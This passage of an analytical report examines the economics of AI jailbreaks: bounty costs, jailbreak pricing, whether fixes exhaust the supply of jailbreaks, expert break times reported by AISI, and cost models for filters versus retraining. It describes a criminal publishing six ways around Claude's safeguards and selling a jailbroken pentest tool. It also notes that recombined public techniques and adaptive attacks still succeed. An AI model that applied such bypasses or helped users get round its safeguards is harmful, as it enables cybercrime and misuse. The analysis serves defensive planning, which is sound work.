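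Developers do have a reason to be selective, because checking reports costs money. Pesoli and colleagues divide the total cost of producing and checking reports by the number of genuine ones. Suppose an open programme receives 1,000 reports, each takes half an hour to check at $100 an hour, and 20 are genuine. Checking alone costs $50,000, or $2,500 for each genuine report. A restricted programme that receives 200 reports, 20 of them genuine, spends $500 on each genuine report. The comparison assumes that the restrictions exclude no genuine reports, which critics doubt. The essay suggests using language models to grade submissions, which would make an open programme cheaper.

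Apple reduces the cost of checking in another way, by building "target flags" into its operating systems that a researcher can capture only by gaining a certain level of control. Apple can verify a captured flag automatically and confirm the reward before it has a fix. AI developers could do something similar with a fixed set of test questions, although someone would still have to judge whether the answers were accurate and harmful.

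### A Claude bypass becomes a product

Criminals can often get jailbreaks for free. The dataset that Piet and colleagues used to test their detector included 76 jailbreaks from a public sharing website. Someone who pays is therefore often buying convenience or access to a model, and the price may be a poor measure of how hard the jailbreak was to find.

*Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026) describes a case from 2026 that follows this pattern. On 13 March, a criminal using the name Trim, whose activities the security company Cato Networks investigated, posted instructions on a criminal forum for six ways around Claude Opus's safeguards. Trim charged nothing for the techniques and told readers that an illegal reseller sold access to Claude's programming interface for $4.

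On 21 June, 100 days later, Trim presented AI Pentest Checker, a platform that looks for flaws in websites, tries to confirm them and writes a report. It used Claude Opus 4.8 for the main work, GLM-5 to explain the flaws, and 14 ordinary security tools. Trim claimed the platform could check a website and produce a report in under ten minutes. The first 50 testers got free access keys, and Trim was looking for partners to help make money from the service.

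Antipov reports no paid subscriptions and no independent test of the platform, so the case shows an attempt to sell jailbroken access but doesn't establish a market price. Customers would also have been paying for more than the bypass, because the tool ran security software and interpreted the results for them.

It is unclear how long the original techniques lasted. The platform used Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released after Trim's March post, so either some of the techniques still worked or Trim had found replacements. Anthropic may have blocked all six by then without stopping the business.

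The $4 is the price of access, not of a jailbreak, and it isn't clear how much use it bought. But it suggests that banning accounts may cost attackers little. If a replacement costs $4, an attacker banned 100 times would spend $400, plus the time needed to start again. Buying another account helps less against a filter that blocks the jailbreak technique.

### How faster fixes lower the price

A buyer who expects a jailbreak to stop working soon will pay less for it. Suppose a criminal could earn an extra $1,000 a day with a jailbreak, but must first spend $2,000 fitting it into existing tools. If the criminal has no other way to earn that money, they would pay at most $1,000 for each day before the developer patches it, minus the $2,000.

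Now suppose the criminal could earn $800 of that $1,000 using an unrestricted model that anyone can download. The jailbreak then adds only $200 a day. The table shows the highest price worth paying in each case, ignoring the risk of arrest.

| Days until the fix | No alternative | Alternative earns $800 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | $58,000 | $10,000 |
| 20 | $18,000 | $2,000 |
| 5 | $3,000 | Nothing |
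| 2 | Nothing | Nothing |

Cutting the time to a fix by 75%, from 20 days to five, lowers the first price by 83% because the setup cost stays the same. A good alternative also lowers the price, even if the developer does nothing. Trim named three other models as backups for Claude, so criminals do consider alternatives.

A seller can make up for a low price by finding more customers. Ten criminals paying $3,000 each would bring in $30,000, but ten users produce more suspicious traffic and make it more likely that somebody reports the technique. If the developer then blocks it after three days instead of five, each criminal would pay at most $1,000, and the seller would collect at most $10,000 in total. A technique sold to only one buyer is harder to detect, which is one reason a wealthy buyer may pay extra for exclusivity.

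The example assumes that the attacker earns money steadily. Someone who needs one dangerous answer can get it on the first day, so fixing the jailbreak in five days instead of 60 barely changes what that person would pay. Faster fixes lower the price more when the buyer wants the jailbreak for repeated crimes, such as breaking into one company after another.

### Does a high price mean good security?

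In September 2019, the broker Zerodium offered more for an Android exploit than for an iPhone exploit for the first time. CERT-EU (2019), the security team for European Union institutions, thought Android's improving security might explain the change. But Zerodium had also cut some iPhone prices to follow the market, and brokers may cut prices when they have plenty of exploits. Customers could also have become more interested in targeting Android users. The price change fits any of these explanations.

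Operation Zero attributed its 2023 price increase to "high demand on the market". Phones may also have become harder to hack, but without information about demand, even a large price rise can't be credited to better security.

Low prices are just as ambiguous, because an inexpensive exploit can still do a lot of damage. Crowdfense lists $100,000 for an exploit that takes control of a Cisco or Fortinet firewall, a small fraction of its price for an iPhone exploit chain. Trend Micro considers such firewall exploits underpriced, because state-backed groups have used a single one against hundreds of victims. The low price makes these attacks more attractive.

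A low price for a jailbreak can be a sign of good protection. In the example above, the price falls to $3,000 if the developer fixes the jailbreak within five days. It also falls if the jailbreak is easy to find or if a free model does nearly as well. An outsider who sees only the price can't tell why it is low.

Anthropic's draft severity scale avoids this problem by scoring the causes separately. One score covers what the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, and another covers how easily the attacker could obtain the technique. Anthropic illustrates the first with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner detects the flaw today, so the same jailbreak would add nothing, and its market value would have fallen sharply without any improvement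 in the model's safeguards.

Bounties are a different kind of price, because the developer chooses the amount. OpenAI may have doubled its biology reward because jailbreaks had become harder to find, because GPT-5.6 was more capable, or because too few researchers had applied. A bounty becomes more informative if many qualified people know about it and nobody claims it. Apple's bounty programme has covered Gatekeeper, the Mac feature that checks new applications, since 2020. Apple has never received a report of a complete bypass that requires no action by the user. This is reasonable evidence that such a bypass is hard to find, though a researcher could have sold one secretly.

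An unclaimed jailbreak bounty is weaker evidence when the developer admits few people and runs the test for only three months. It would be far more useful if the developer published the number of participants, the hours they spent and their partial successes. Outsiders could then estimate the cost of an attack directly, as FAR.AI does, instead of inferring it from the reward.

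## Do fixes reduce the supply of new jailbreaks?

A fix is worth more if it also makes the next jailbreak harder to find. If a model has only a few jailbreaks, each fix leaves fewer for attackers to find, and repeated retraining can eventually make the model very hard to break. If the number is practically unlimited, a fix only delays attackers until they find another.

If all of a model's jailbreaks are equally easy to find and an expert needs six hours on average to find the first, halving the number of jailbreaks doubles the average search time to twelve hours.

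| Jailbreaks fixed so far | Time to find the next, out of 10 | Time to find the next, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| 5 | 12 hours | 6 hours 2 minutes |
| 9 | 60 hours | 6 hours 3 minutes |
| 500 | None left | 12 hours |

Nine fixes make the attacker's work ten times harder in the first case and hardly change it in the second. Security researchers have argued for over twenty years about which case is closer to ordinary software.

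### The dispute over software flaws

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla tested whether finding and patching software flaws leaves fewer for attackers. After cleaning a public database from May 2003, he had 1,391 flaws for which he could estimate when each entered the software. If flaws were running out, people should find fewer of them in a given release as it ages.

Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate at which flaws were discovered in four programs, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no significant trend. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. The pooled data did show a decline, but part of it arose because the database ended in 2003 and so couldn't include five-year-old flaws in a program released in 2000. Even if the whole decline were real, he estimated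 that it would take 2.5 to 3.5 years to find half of the flaws. Severe flaws ran out slightly more slowly than the rest.

These tests are weak because the four programs had between 39 and 111 flaws each, and a slow decline is easy to miss in such small numbers. Rescorla concluded only that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment replied with evidence from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. He found that its flaws were running out, though he later reported that the decline was slower and began later than he first estimated.

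The later estimate, from *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), covers 15 versions of OpenBSD over 7.5 years. Code present at the start made up 61% of the final version and contained 62% of the reported flaws. The paper found strong statistical evidence that people reported fewer flaws in this original code over time. But the decline was slow, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years for the original flaws. That is close to Rescorla's best case, so the disagreement is more about whether the decline is proven than about how fast it could be.

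*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. Both programs became more secure with age, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

All of these studies count reported flaws, and the count depends on how hard people look. If researchers lose interest in an old program, reports will fall even if many flaws remain. Rescorla acknowledged that he had no separate measure of effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in the open-source projects Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people contributing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Their result doesn't show whether more flaws attracted more people or more people fixed more flaws.

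*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) describes a "honeymoon" between a software version's release and the discovery of its first flaws, and attributes it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the software. A new AI model could have a similar quiet period, which its developer might mistake for robustness.

### Would anyone else have found the flaw?

A fix prevents attacks only if attackers know about the flaw or would have found it. Rescorla used this point to argue that reporting a flaw can do more harm than good. In his model, someone who finds an unknown flaw should disclose it only if

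p × (C₁ + C₂) > C₂

where p is the chance that an attacker would find the same flaw, C₁ is the damage attackers would do while they alone knew about it, and C₂ is the damage after it becomes public, when many users have not yet installed the patch. If C₁ is $50,000 and C₂ is $100,000, disclosure pays only if p is above two-thirds.

The best-known estimate of p comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. It covered more than 200 exploits whose owners had kept the underlying flaws secret. The flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years before becoming public, and outsiders found about 5.7% of them each year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of someone else finding a given flaw within 6.9 years would be about 33%, half the probability required to justify disclosure in the example.

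Lifetimes varied widely around the average. In RAND's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits*, a quarter of the lifetimes were shorter than about 18 months and another quarter were longer than 9.5 years. Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw that predicted how long it would last.

Some people in the exploit trade thought the estimated lifetimes were too long. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown, whose company Exodus sells exploits, puts the average closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. He said that patching and disclosure had become much more common in the previous five years. If so, older exploits would make the average look too high.

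Estimates of the collision rate, the share of flaws that someone else also finds, may be too low. Ablon defines a collision in her slides, also called *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, as a flaw that someone else discovers and discloses. A flaw that two intelligence agencies both find and keep secret is therefore not counted. A critic on a mailing list told Rescorla that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question that needed more study.

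Rescorla's case against disclosure mostly does not apply to hosted AI models. A fix to a hosted model protects every user at once and need not reveal the jailbreak, so C₂ is close to zero. A jailbreak is then worth fixing if there is a real chance that an attacker will find it and the fix costs less than the misuse it prevents. Rescorla noted that the calculation would change if vendors could fix flaws without disclosing them.

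Researchers can also use collisions to estimate how many jailbreaks exist. Suppose one team finds 20 jailbreaks in a model, another finds 25, and five are on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's jailbreaks. If it has found the same share of all jailbreaks, its 25 are a quarter of the total, which is therefore about 100. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if both teams start with the same well-known techniques, because their lists will overlap more than chance would predict. Developers who run bounty programmes could make this estimate from the duplicate reports they receive, but none appears to have published one.

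### How long experts need to break a model

For AI models, the closest thing to a long-term record is how long testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) take to find a jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. The first took an expert ten minutes to break and the second more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The table adds three later models, using the developers' system cards and, for Fable 5, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank.

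| Model | What the jailbreak unlocked | Time needed | What the developer did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unnamed model, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Not reported |
| Second unnamed model, six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyberattacks, including long agent tasks | 6 hours | Updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version |
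| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Single exchanges, then agent tasks | Hours, then days | No announced fix for this jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyberattacks, including long agent tasks | Often hours, in every round | Mitigated the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expects similar ones |

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had given AISI. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check them because the configuration OpenAI sent back contained an error. In separate tests by outside experts, the version OpenAI released blocked every serious cyber jailbreak those experts had found.

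Anthropic described AISI's work on Fable 5 at launch as progress towards a universal jailbreak, so it may not belong in quite the same category as the others. In the model's system card, Anthropic calls its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible" to jailbreak. The classifier Anthropic added in July targeted Amazon's technique, and the company does not appear to have said whether it also stops AISI's.

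OpenAI reports that the best universal jailbreak its automated search found for GPT-5.6 let the model solve 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on. After further work, OpenAI cut that rate to zero. AISI's testers found other universal jailbreaks that the search had missed.

### Do longer searches mean fewer jailbreaks?

The jump from ten minutes to seven hours shows that defences can improve a great deal in six months. AISI found that a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The gains came mainly from developers' work on safeguards.

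But the expert broke the first model by looking up and applying a public attack, and had to invent a new one for the second. The 40-fold increase shows that the second developer had blocked the known attacks. It is weak evidence of how many unknown ones remained, because even a model with thousands of undiscovered jailbreaks takes longer to break once the public ones stop working.

The later rows don't continue the trend either. Six hours for a cyber jailbreak can't be compared directly with seven hours for a biological one, because developers protect some subjects much more heavily than others. Davies, who works on AISI's attacks, reports that one model took about five hours to break on biology and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. He calls time "a pretty rough metric" and adds that his team's methods improve whenever the defences do. If attackers became four times as efficient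 between two releases and still needed six hours, the second model would be four times as hard to break.

Results also depend heavily on who is searching. Fable 5 withstood more than 1,000 hours of testing in a bounty programme, but AISI's experts found a jailbreak that worked for single exchanges within hours. OpenAI says its regular outside testers carry their knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next. They can therefore take less time to find a jailbreak even if there are fewer to find.

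Other tests show known attacks failing while new ones still succeed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks that used a fixed disguise almost never worked. Most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

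The clearest evidence of a large supply is that attackers can still succeed by recombining old techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that combinations of simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models that FAR.AI tested. Suppose attackers know 20 techniques and use two or three at a time, giving 1,330 combinations. A fix that blocks one combination leaves 1,329. A fix that makes the model immune to one technique, however it is combined, removes 190, or 14%. One new technique would then add 190 back. Most combinations would not work in practice, but the example shows why retraining reduces the supply only to the extent that it generalises beyond the attacks used in training.

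FAR.AI found no such jailbreaks at low cost in the other two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The most plausible reading of this evidence is that fixes can exhaust the supply of jailbreaks that are cheap to find, but are far from exhausting the expensive ones. Specialist teams still find jailbreaks in every round, even in well-defended models where a casual attacker may find none.

A better test would be to attack the same model repeatedly, fix each jailbreak before starting the next search, and record how long each search takes. If the times rose from six hours to 12 and then 60, jailbreaks would be running out, but if they stayed at about six hours after dozens of fixes, the supply would be large. AISI's rounds on GPT-5.6 roughly followed this procedure, but the published account includes only the general statement that jailbreaks often took hours, not a time for each round.

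Delaying misuse can be worthwhile even if jailbreaks never run out. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. Defenders can use this delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", to repair software or prepare for new threats.

### New versions and faster searches

OpenBSD's flaws declined in code that nobody had changed for years. AI models rarely stay unchanged that long, because developers often replace them within months. The fastest rate that Rescorla considered possible for software would remove half the flaws in 2.5 years. If a model's jailbreaks ran out at that rate, only about 3% would be gone after six weeks, the time between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The next version might introduce new ones.

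The developer's collection of attacks does last. A developer can keep known jailbreaks fixed across versions by rerunning old attacks against each new model, as OpenAI does, and training new guards on them.

AI systems now help find attacks, so new jailbreaks appear faster even if the number of undiscovered ones stays the same. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CNAS says the technique made finding jailbreaks easier again, only a month after Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. CNAS expects the advantage to keep shifting between attackers and defenders, and wants the US government to review the balance every month.

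Faster searches also help the developer if it searches before attackers do. In the example with 1,000 jailbreaks, one expert would need about 4,200 hours to find half of them, since each fix makes the next search slightly longer. A search ten times as fast would need about 420 hours, which a developer could finish before a release. The developer would then have 500 jailbreaks to fix, and attackers with the same tools would need about 72 minutes to find one of the other 500.

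## How can the choice be put into numbers?

A developer that expects new jailbreaks to keep coming has to decide repeatedly whether to rely on a filter or pay to retrain. The better choice depends on a few quantities, most of which the developer could estimate from its own records. No developer appears to have published such a calculation. The one below is this report's own, and its examples use invented figures.

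### One attack class

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Daily harm from the attack class if the developer does nothing | $20,000 |
| r_f | Residual success rate with a filter | 5% |
| r_r | Residual success rate after retraining | 2% |
| c | Daily cost of the filter, including false positives | $4,000 |
| K | Cost of retraining once, including testing and release | $2 million |

Suppose the model receives two million harmless requests a day and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, or 2,000. If each wrongly blocked request costs the user or the company $1.50, these errors cost $3,000 a day. Running the filter costs another $1,000, bringing the total to $4,000 a day.

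Doing nothing costs h a day. With a filter, some attacks still work and the developer also pays for the filter, so the daily cost is r_f × h + c. The filter is worth having while the developer waits for something better if

(1 − r_f) × h > c.

In the example, the filter costs $4,000 a day and prevents $19,000 of harm a day, so the developer should use it. With the filter, the total daily cost is $5,000, which is $4,000 for the filter and $1,000 of remaining harm.

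After retraining, the developer can remove the filter and pays only for the attacks that still work, r_r × h, or $400 a day. Retraining therefore saves

s = (r_f − r_r) × h + c = 0.03 × $20,000 + $4,000 = $4,600 a day.

Retraining pays off if the daily saving, s, multiplied by the number of days the retrained model will stay in service, exceeds the cost, K. Here, breaking even takes 435 days, longer than many leading models last before their developers replace them.

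The filter also limits the harm while the developer prepares the new model. If retraining takes 60 days, the attack without a filter does $1.2 million of harm in that time. With a filter in place after two days, the cost over the same period is $330,000.

About 87% of the saving from retraining comes from removing the filter, and 13% from stopping more attacks. Even if retraining stopped every attack, it would take 400 days to pay for itself. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

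| Change | Daily saving from retraining | Days until it pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,600 | 435 |
| Harm doubles to $40,000 a day | $5,200 | 385 |
| Filter lets 20% of attacks through | $7,600 | 263 |
| Retraining lets 4% through | $4,200 | 476 |
| Filter costs $2,000 a day | $2,600 | 769 |
| Retraining costs $1 million | $4,600 | 217 |

Harm is the hardest input to estimate, but doubling it shortens the wait by only 50 days, because the filter already stops most of the harm. A developer that wants a better estimate of s should start with its false positives, which it can measure.

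Retraining saves much less if the developer keeps the filter anyway. If the two defences failed independently, only 0.1% of attacks would get past both. Retraining would then save $980 a day and take more than five and a half years to recover its cost. In the example, keeping the filter after retraining would prevent another $380 of harm a day but cost $4,000 a day. The filter would be worth keeping only for attack classes whose harm exceeded about $210,000 a day.

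The filter may not be worth using against a minor jailbreak. If the harm is $3,000 a day, the filter prevents $2,850 of it but costs $4,000. The developer should then leave the jailbreak unpatched until it retrains the model. Retraining would save $2,940 a day.

One retraining run can cover several attack classes. With ten classes like the one in the example, the saving is $46,000 a day and the run pays for itself after about 43 days. If collecting attacks and checking the results cost an extra $50,000 for each class, the run would pay for itself after 54 days. Handling many classes together strengthens the case for retraining more than any of the changes in the table.

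### A steady stream of new classes

Suppose new attack classes arrive at a steady rate of λ a day, and the developer filters each one immediately, then retrains the model every τ days to deal with all the classes that have built up. Retraining more often costs more but leaves fewer filters running.

Each run costs K, or K/τ a day when spread over the interval. The number of classes waiting rises from zero just after a run to λτ just before the next one, so the average is λτ/2. Each waiting class costs s more per day than it would after retraining. The average daily cost is therefore

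K/τ + λsτ/2.

The first part falls as the interval gets longer and the second part rises. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

τ = √(2K/(λs)).

With the figures above, the best interval between retraining runs is about 114 days for two new classes a month and about 81 days for four. Doubling the rate of new classes therefore justifies retraining only about 1.4 times as often, because each run covers more classes. Businesses use the same formula to decide how much stock to order at a time, with the cost of placing an order in place of K.

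| Retraining interval | Daily cost, two new classes a month | Daily cost, four new classes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $71,300 | $75,900 |
| 60 days | $42,500 | $51,700 |
| 81 days | $37,100 | $49,500 |
| 114 days | $35,000 | $52,500 |
| 180 days | $38,700 | $66,300 |
| 365 days | $61,400 | $117,400 |

Small errors in the interval add little to the cost. A developer that expects two new classes a month but gets four will retrain every 114 days instead of every 81, which costs only 6% more than the best interval. Retraining twice or half as often as is optimal costs 25% more. With two new classes a month, retraining every month or every 15 months costs about twice the minimum.

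Some costs don't affect the best interval between runs. If each class adds a fixed amount to the cost of the next run, the developer pays that amount once, no matter when the run takes place. A delay between choosing the training data and releasing the model doesn't change the best interval either, but with two new classes a month, a 60-day delay adds $18,400 a day because every class waits 60 days longer for its fix.

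The formula assumes the model stays in service indefinitely. If a new version will replace it and fix the jailbreak classes still waiting for a patch, the developer must compare the cost of an extra run with what the run would save before the replacement. With two classes a month, a single run halfway through the model's life pays only if that life is longer than about 161 days. A model that lasts a year justifies two extra runs, and one that lasts 90 days justifies none.

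*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) proves a related limit for models in general. Let T be the number of periods in which the developer could retrain, r the number of retraining runs already planned, and L the largest difference in performance between one version and the next. The benefit of one more run is at most L(T − r)². Once that limit falls below the cost of a run, measured on the same scale, no further run can be worthwhile. If T is 12, L is 1 and a run costs 30, the developer should consider at most seven runs. The best number may be much lower, because the limit assumes the largest possible benefit.

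These results support adding jailbreak fixes to the next planned version, which costs less than a separate run. If adding the fixes cost $250,000 and two new classes of jailbreak appeared each month, the best interval between updates would be about 40 days, roughly the gap between the releases of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

### Deciding without a forecast

A developer can decide when to retrain without predicting how many attack classes will appear next month. At the best interval, the cost that has built up since the last run, λsτ²/2, equals K, the price of a run. The developer can therefore keep a running total of what its unpatched classes cost each day and retrain when the total reaches K, which is $2 million in the example.

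This rule has a guarantee from a similar problem in computer networking. A computer that receives packets of data has to confirm their arrival. One confirmation can cover several packets, but waiting to combine them delays the sender. Dooly, Goldman and Scott proposed sending a confirmation as soon as the total delay of the waiting packets equals the cost of a confirmation. *Online TCP Acknowledgment under General Delays* (Bhore, Pawłowski and Umboh, 2026) describes their result that this never costs more than twice as much as the best choice made with a perfect forecast. Attack classes correspond to packets, and retraining corresponds to a confirmation. A class that costs more per day can count as several packets.

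In the worst case, ten classes appear on the same day and no more arrive for the rest of the model's long life. A developer with a perfect forecast would retrain immediately, for $2 million. A developer following the rule would wait about 43 days, during which the classes would cost it $2 million, and then spend $2 million on retraining, for a total of $4 million. But if a new version had replaced the model after 30 days, waiting would have been the right choice.

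According to *Dynamic TCP acknowledgement*, no rule that always makes the same choice in the same situation can guarantee a factor better than two. A rule that partly randomises its timing can reduce the factor to about 1.58 on average. A developer may do better than either rule because it probably has better information than a network computer, such as its own release schedule. The guarantee assumes that retraining takes effect immediately and fixes every waiting class.

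The rule shortens the interval between patches when attacks come in bursts. Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* models software in which people discover most flaws soon after release. The model minimises the combined cost of attacks, development and verification, and shows that an earlier patch is not always better. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, falling from eight new classes a month soon after launch to one a month, the best interval rises from about 57 days to 161. A fixed schedule would patch too slowly at first and then be too expensive.

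A fixed schedule also ignores how serious the jailbreak classes waiting for a patch are, while a severity rule ignores how many have built up. *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management* compares companies' policies for installing software patches and finds that some policies based on a single measure are never the best choice. No single policy suits every system. Adding up the running cost accounts for time, severity and number together, but its accuracy depends on the developer's estimate of each class's cost.

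That estimate should reflect what people ask the model. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) measures the cost of keeping an old model by its expected errors on users' queries. Most methods for detecting outdated models measure only how much the data has changed, so they can trigger retraining over a change that affects hardly any queries. The estimate should likewise give much more weight to a familiar jailbreak that has become popular than to a new one that nobody uses.

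### How false positives add up

So far, each class has had its own filter. If 20 filters each block 0.1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, a harmless request has a 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, chance of passing all of them, so together they block about 2%. For the model with two million harmless requests a day, that is nearly 40,000 blocked requests, at a cost of $59,000.

The filters may block some of the same harmless requests. If they all blocked the same ones, the total would still be 0.1%. Filters aimed at disguised chemistry questions may well overlap, but a filter for chemistry and one for hacking probably block different users. The developer can measure the overlap by running all the filters on the same sample of ordinary traffic.

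The developer can avoid the build-up of false positives by retraining a single guard classifier on all 20 attack classes and then resetting its threshold, as Peng and colleagues did, to keep the total false-positive rate at 0.1%. If the new attacks look much like ordinary requests, holding that rate constant means missing more attacks, so the developer has to check both the false-positive rate and the miss rate.

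A shared guard also weakens the case for retraining the main model. If the guard has to keep running for other attacks, retraining against one class no longer saves the guard's cost of $4,000 a day. The only saving is the reduction in harm, (r_f − r_r) × h, worth $600 a day. With two new classes a month, the best interval between retraining runs rises from 114 days to 316, and a separate run recovers its cost only if the model stays in service for at least 447 days.

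A good guard therefore makes retraining the main model less urgent. If the guard let 20% of attacks through instead of 5%, the best interval between retrainings would fall to about 129 days. A jailbreak that the guard cannot detect, perhaps because the necessary information never reaches it, is a much better reason to retrain than another variant that it mostly blocks.

### When filters get worse

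The model holds r_f constant, but filters lose effectiveness as attackers change their methods. In Piet and colleagues' test, the share of jailbreaks that got past the fixed detector rose by about 0.02 percentage points a day. If a filter's residual success rate rose from 5% at that speed, retraining the main model would pay off after 374 days instead of 435.

Refreshing the filter is much cheaper. At that speed, the daily harm rises by $4 each day, so the developer can use the same interval formula, replacing K with the cost of a refresh and λs with $4. If a refresh costs $5,000, the best interval is 50 days, and refreshes and missed attacks together add $200 a day. If attackers study the filter and raise its residual success rate by one percentage point each week, the best interval falls to about 19 days and the added cost rises to $535 a day.

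Piet and colleagues' results suggest that detectors don't need very frequent retraining when attacks change slowly. In the final month of their data, detectors retrained weekly and monthly both caught 99.7% of jailbreaks. Both had started with a month of data labelled by people. Retraining on less data worked badly. When the team used only the half about which the detector was least certain, the share it caught fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the result with no retraining. A developer that wants to spend less should therefore try retraining less often before discarding training data, although the stored data will keep growing.

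### When retraining causes new problems

Retraining may damage the model's other behaviour. The simplest way to account for this is to add the expected loss to K. If each run has a 10% chance of causing a fault that costs $10 million, the expected loss is $1 million, which raises the effective price of a run to $3 million. Retraining against a single class then takes 652 days to pay for itself, and the best interval for two new classes a month rises from 114 days to 140. Testing that halved the risk would be worth $500,000 a run.

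A new version may also be vulnerable to attacks that failed on the old one. If a run fixes ten classes of attack but creates three others that cost just as much to filter, the net reduction is only seven classes, and the run takes 62 days to pay for itself instead of 43. If it creates as many classes as it fixes, it never pays for itself.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that a defender will eventually deal with every attack on a finite list if three conditions hold: each unfixed attack always has at least some minimum chance of discovery, the repairs work, and later updates preserve those repairs. The third condition is most at risk when a developer changes the main model's weights.

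Majumdar and Chavan also show how much faster it is to fix whole classes of attacks. In their example, the defender finds one attack at random each round, which may be one it has already fixed. With 1,000 attacks in 20 classes of 50, clearing the list takes about 7,485 rounds on average if the defender fixes only the attack it finds, and about 72 if it fixes the whole class. If each class repair succeeds only half the time, the average rises to about 144 rounds, still far fewer than with perfect repairs of single attacks.

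The guarantee is weaker if the list of possible attacks keeps growing, for example because models accept longer prompts. Each attack will still get a fix eventually, but at any moment there may be others without one. In the interval model, λ then never falls to zero and the developer never reaches a final retraining run.

### When nobody reports the attack

A filter can stop only jailbreaks the developer knows about. In the example, an unreported class of jailbreaks does $20,000 of harm a day, while a filtered one costs $5,000, so each day of delay in finding a class costs $15,000. With two new classes a month, finding each one ten days sooner would save an average of $10,000 a day, compared with about $3,700 from moving from a 180-day retraining interval to the best one. If money is limited, improving detection may be a better investment than timing retraining more precisely.

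Unreported attacks can also make retraining more valuable. If a run halves the success rate of one unknown attack class, it prevents $10,000 of harm a day, more than twice what it saves on a known class that already has a filter. That benefit depends on whether the training generalises, and the evidence on this is mixed. A developer can't measure the effect on attacks it has never seen, but it could estimate it by leaving some known classes out of the training data and testing the new model on them.

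A developer that counts only the attacks it hears about will underestimate λ and h, most of all for private jailbreaks.

### Is it reasonable to wait for attacks?

In the model so far, the developer responds to attacks after they appear. Formal research shows that waiting can work well under certain conditions, although security experts often recommend looking for weaknesses first.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) compares two defenders with the same budget. The proactive defender knows the whole system in advance but must commit to one division of the budget. The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the system. After each attack, it sees which route the attacker took and moves some of its budget towards that route, favouring the parts that are easiest to defend. Spending more on a route raises the cost of attacking it.

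The team proves that the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender approaches the profit against the best proactive one. With n weak points, a budget of B and T attacks, the difference is at most

B√(ln n/(2T)) + B(ln n + w)/T,

where w depends on how hard the weak points are to defend and equals 1 in the simplest case. With 20 weak points, the difference is at most 16% of the budget per attack after 100 attacks, and about 4% after 1,000. The result holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defender has divided the budget.

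A defender who reacts to attacks can do better than one who plans ahead with poor information. Suppose a system has 20 equally exposed targets and attackers want only one of them. A planner who doesn't know which one will spread the budget evenly, so 5% of it will protect that target. The reactive defender soon learns where the attacks go and concentrates spending there.

These results depend on three assumptions. The first is that no single attack is catastrophic, because the defender needs to survive long enough to learn. The second is that the defender can see the attacks, which isn't true of jailbreaks that attackers keep private. The third is that the defender can move its budget without losing much of it, which is partly true of AI developers. Anthropic moved staff from other teams to work on its cyber safeguards, but a developer can't recover the money it has spent on a retraining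 run.

Barth and colleagues also assume that each extra dollar of defence raises the attacker's cost by the same amount, so no weak point is ever fully closed. They justify this by citing Rescorla for a roughly constant rate of flaw discovery, but his data could not show that the rate was constant. If jailbreaks run out, early searches have a lasting benefit that the comparison leaves out.

Their advice to security managers carries over to AI more easily than the theorem does. They recommend investing in monitoring and in the ability to release fixes quickly. They also warn against overreacting to the latest attack, and suggest considering all past attacks but giving older ones less weight. A developer does something similar when it retrains its guard on every recorded attack, with more examples of recent ones.

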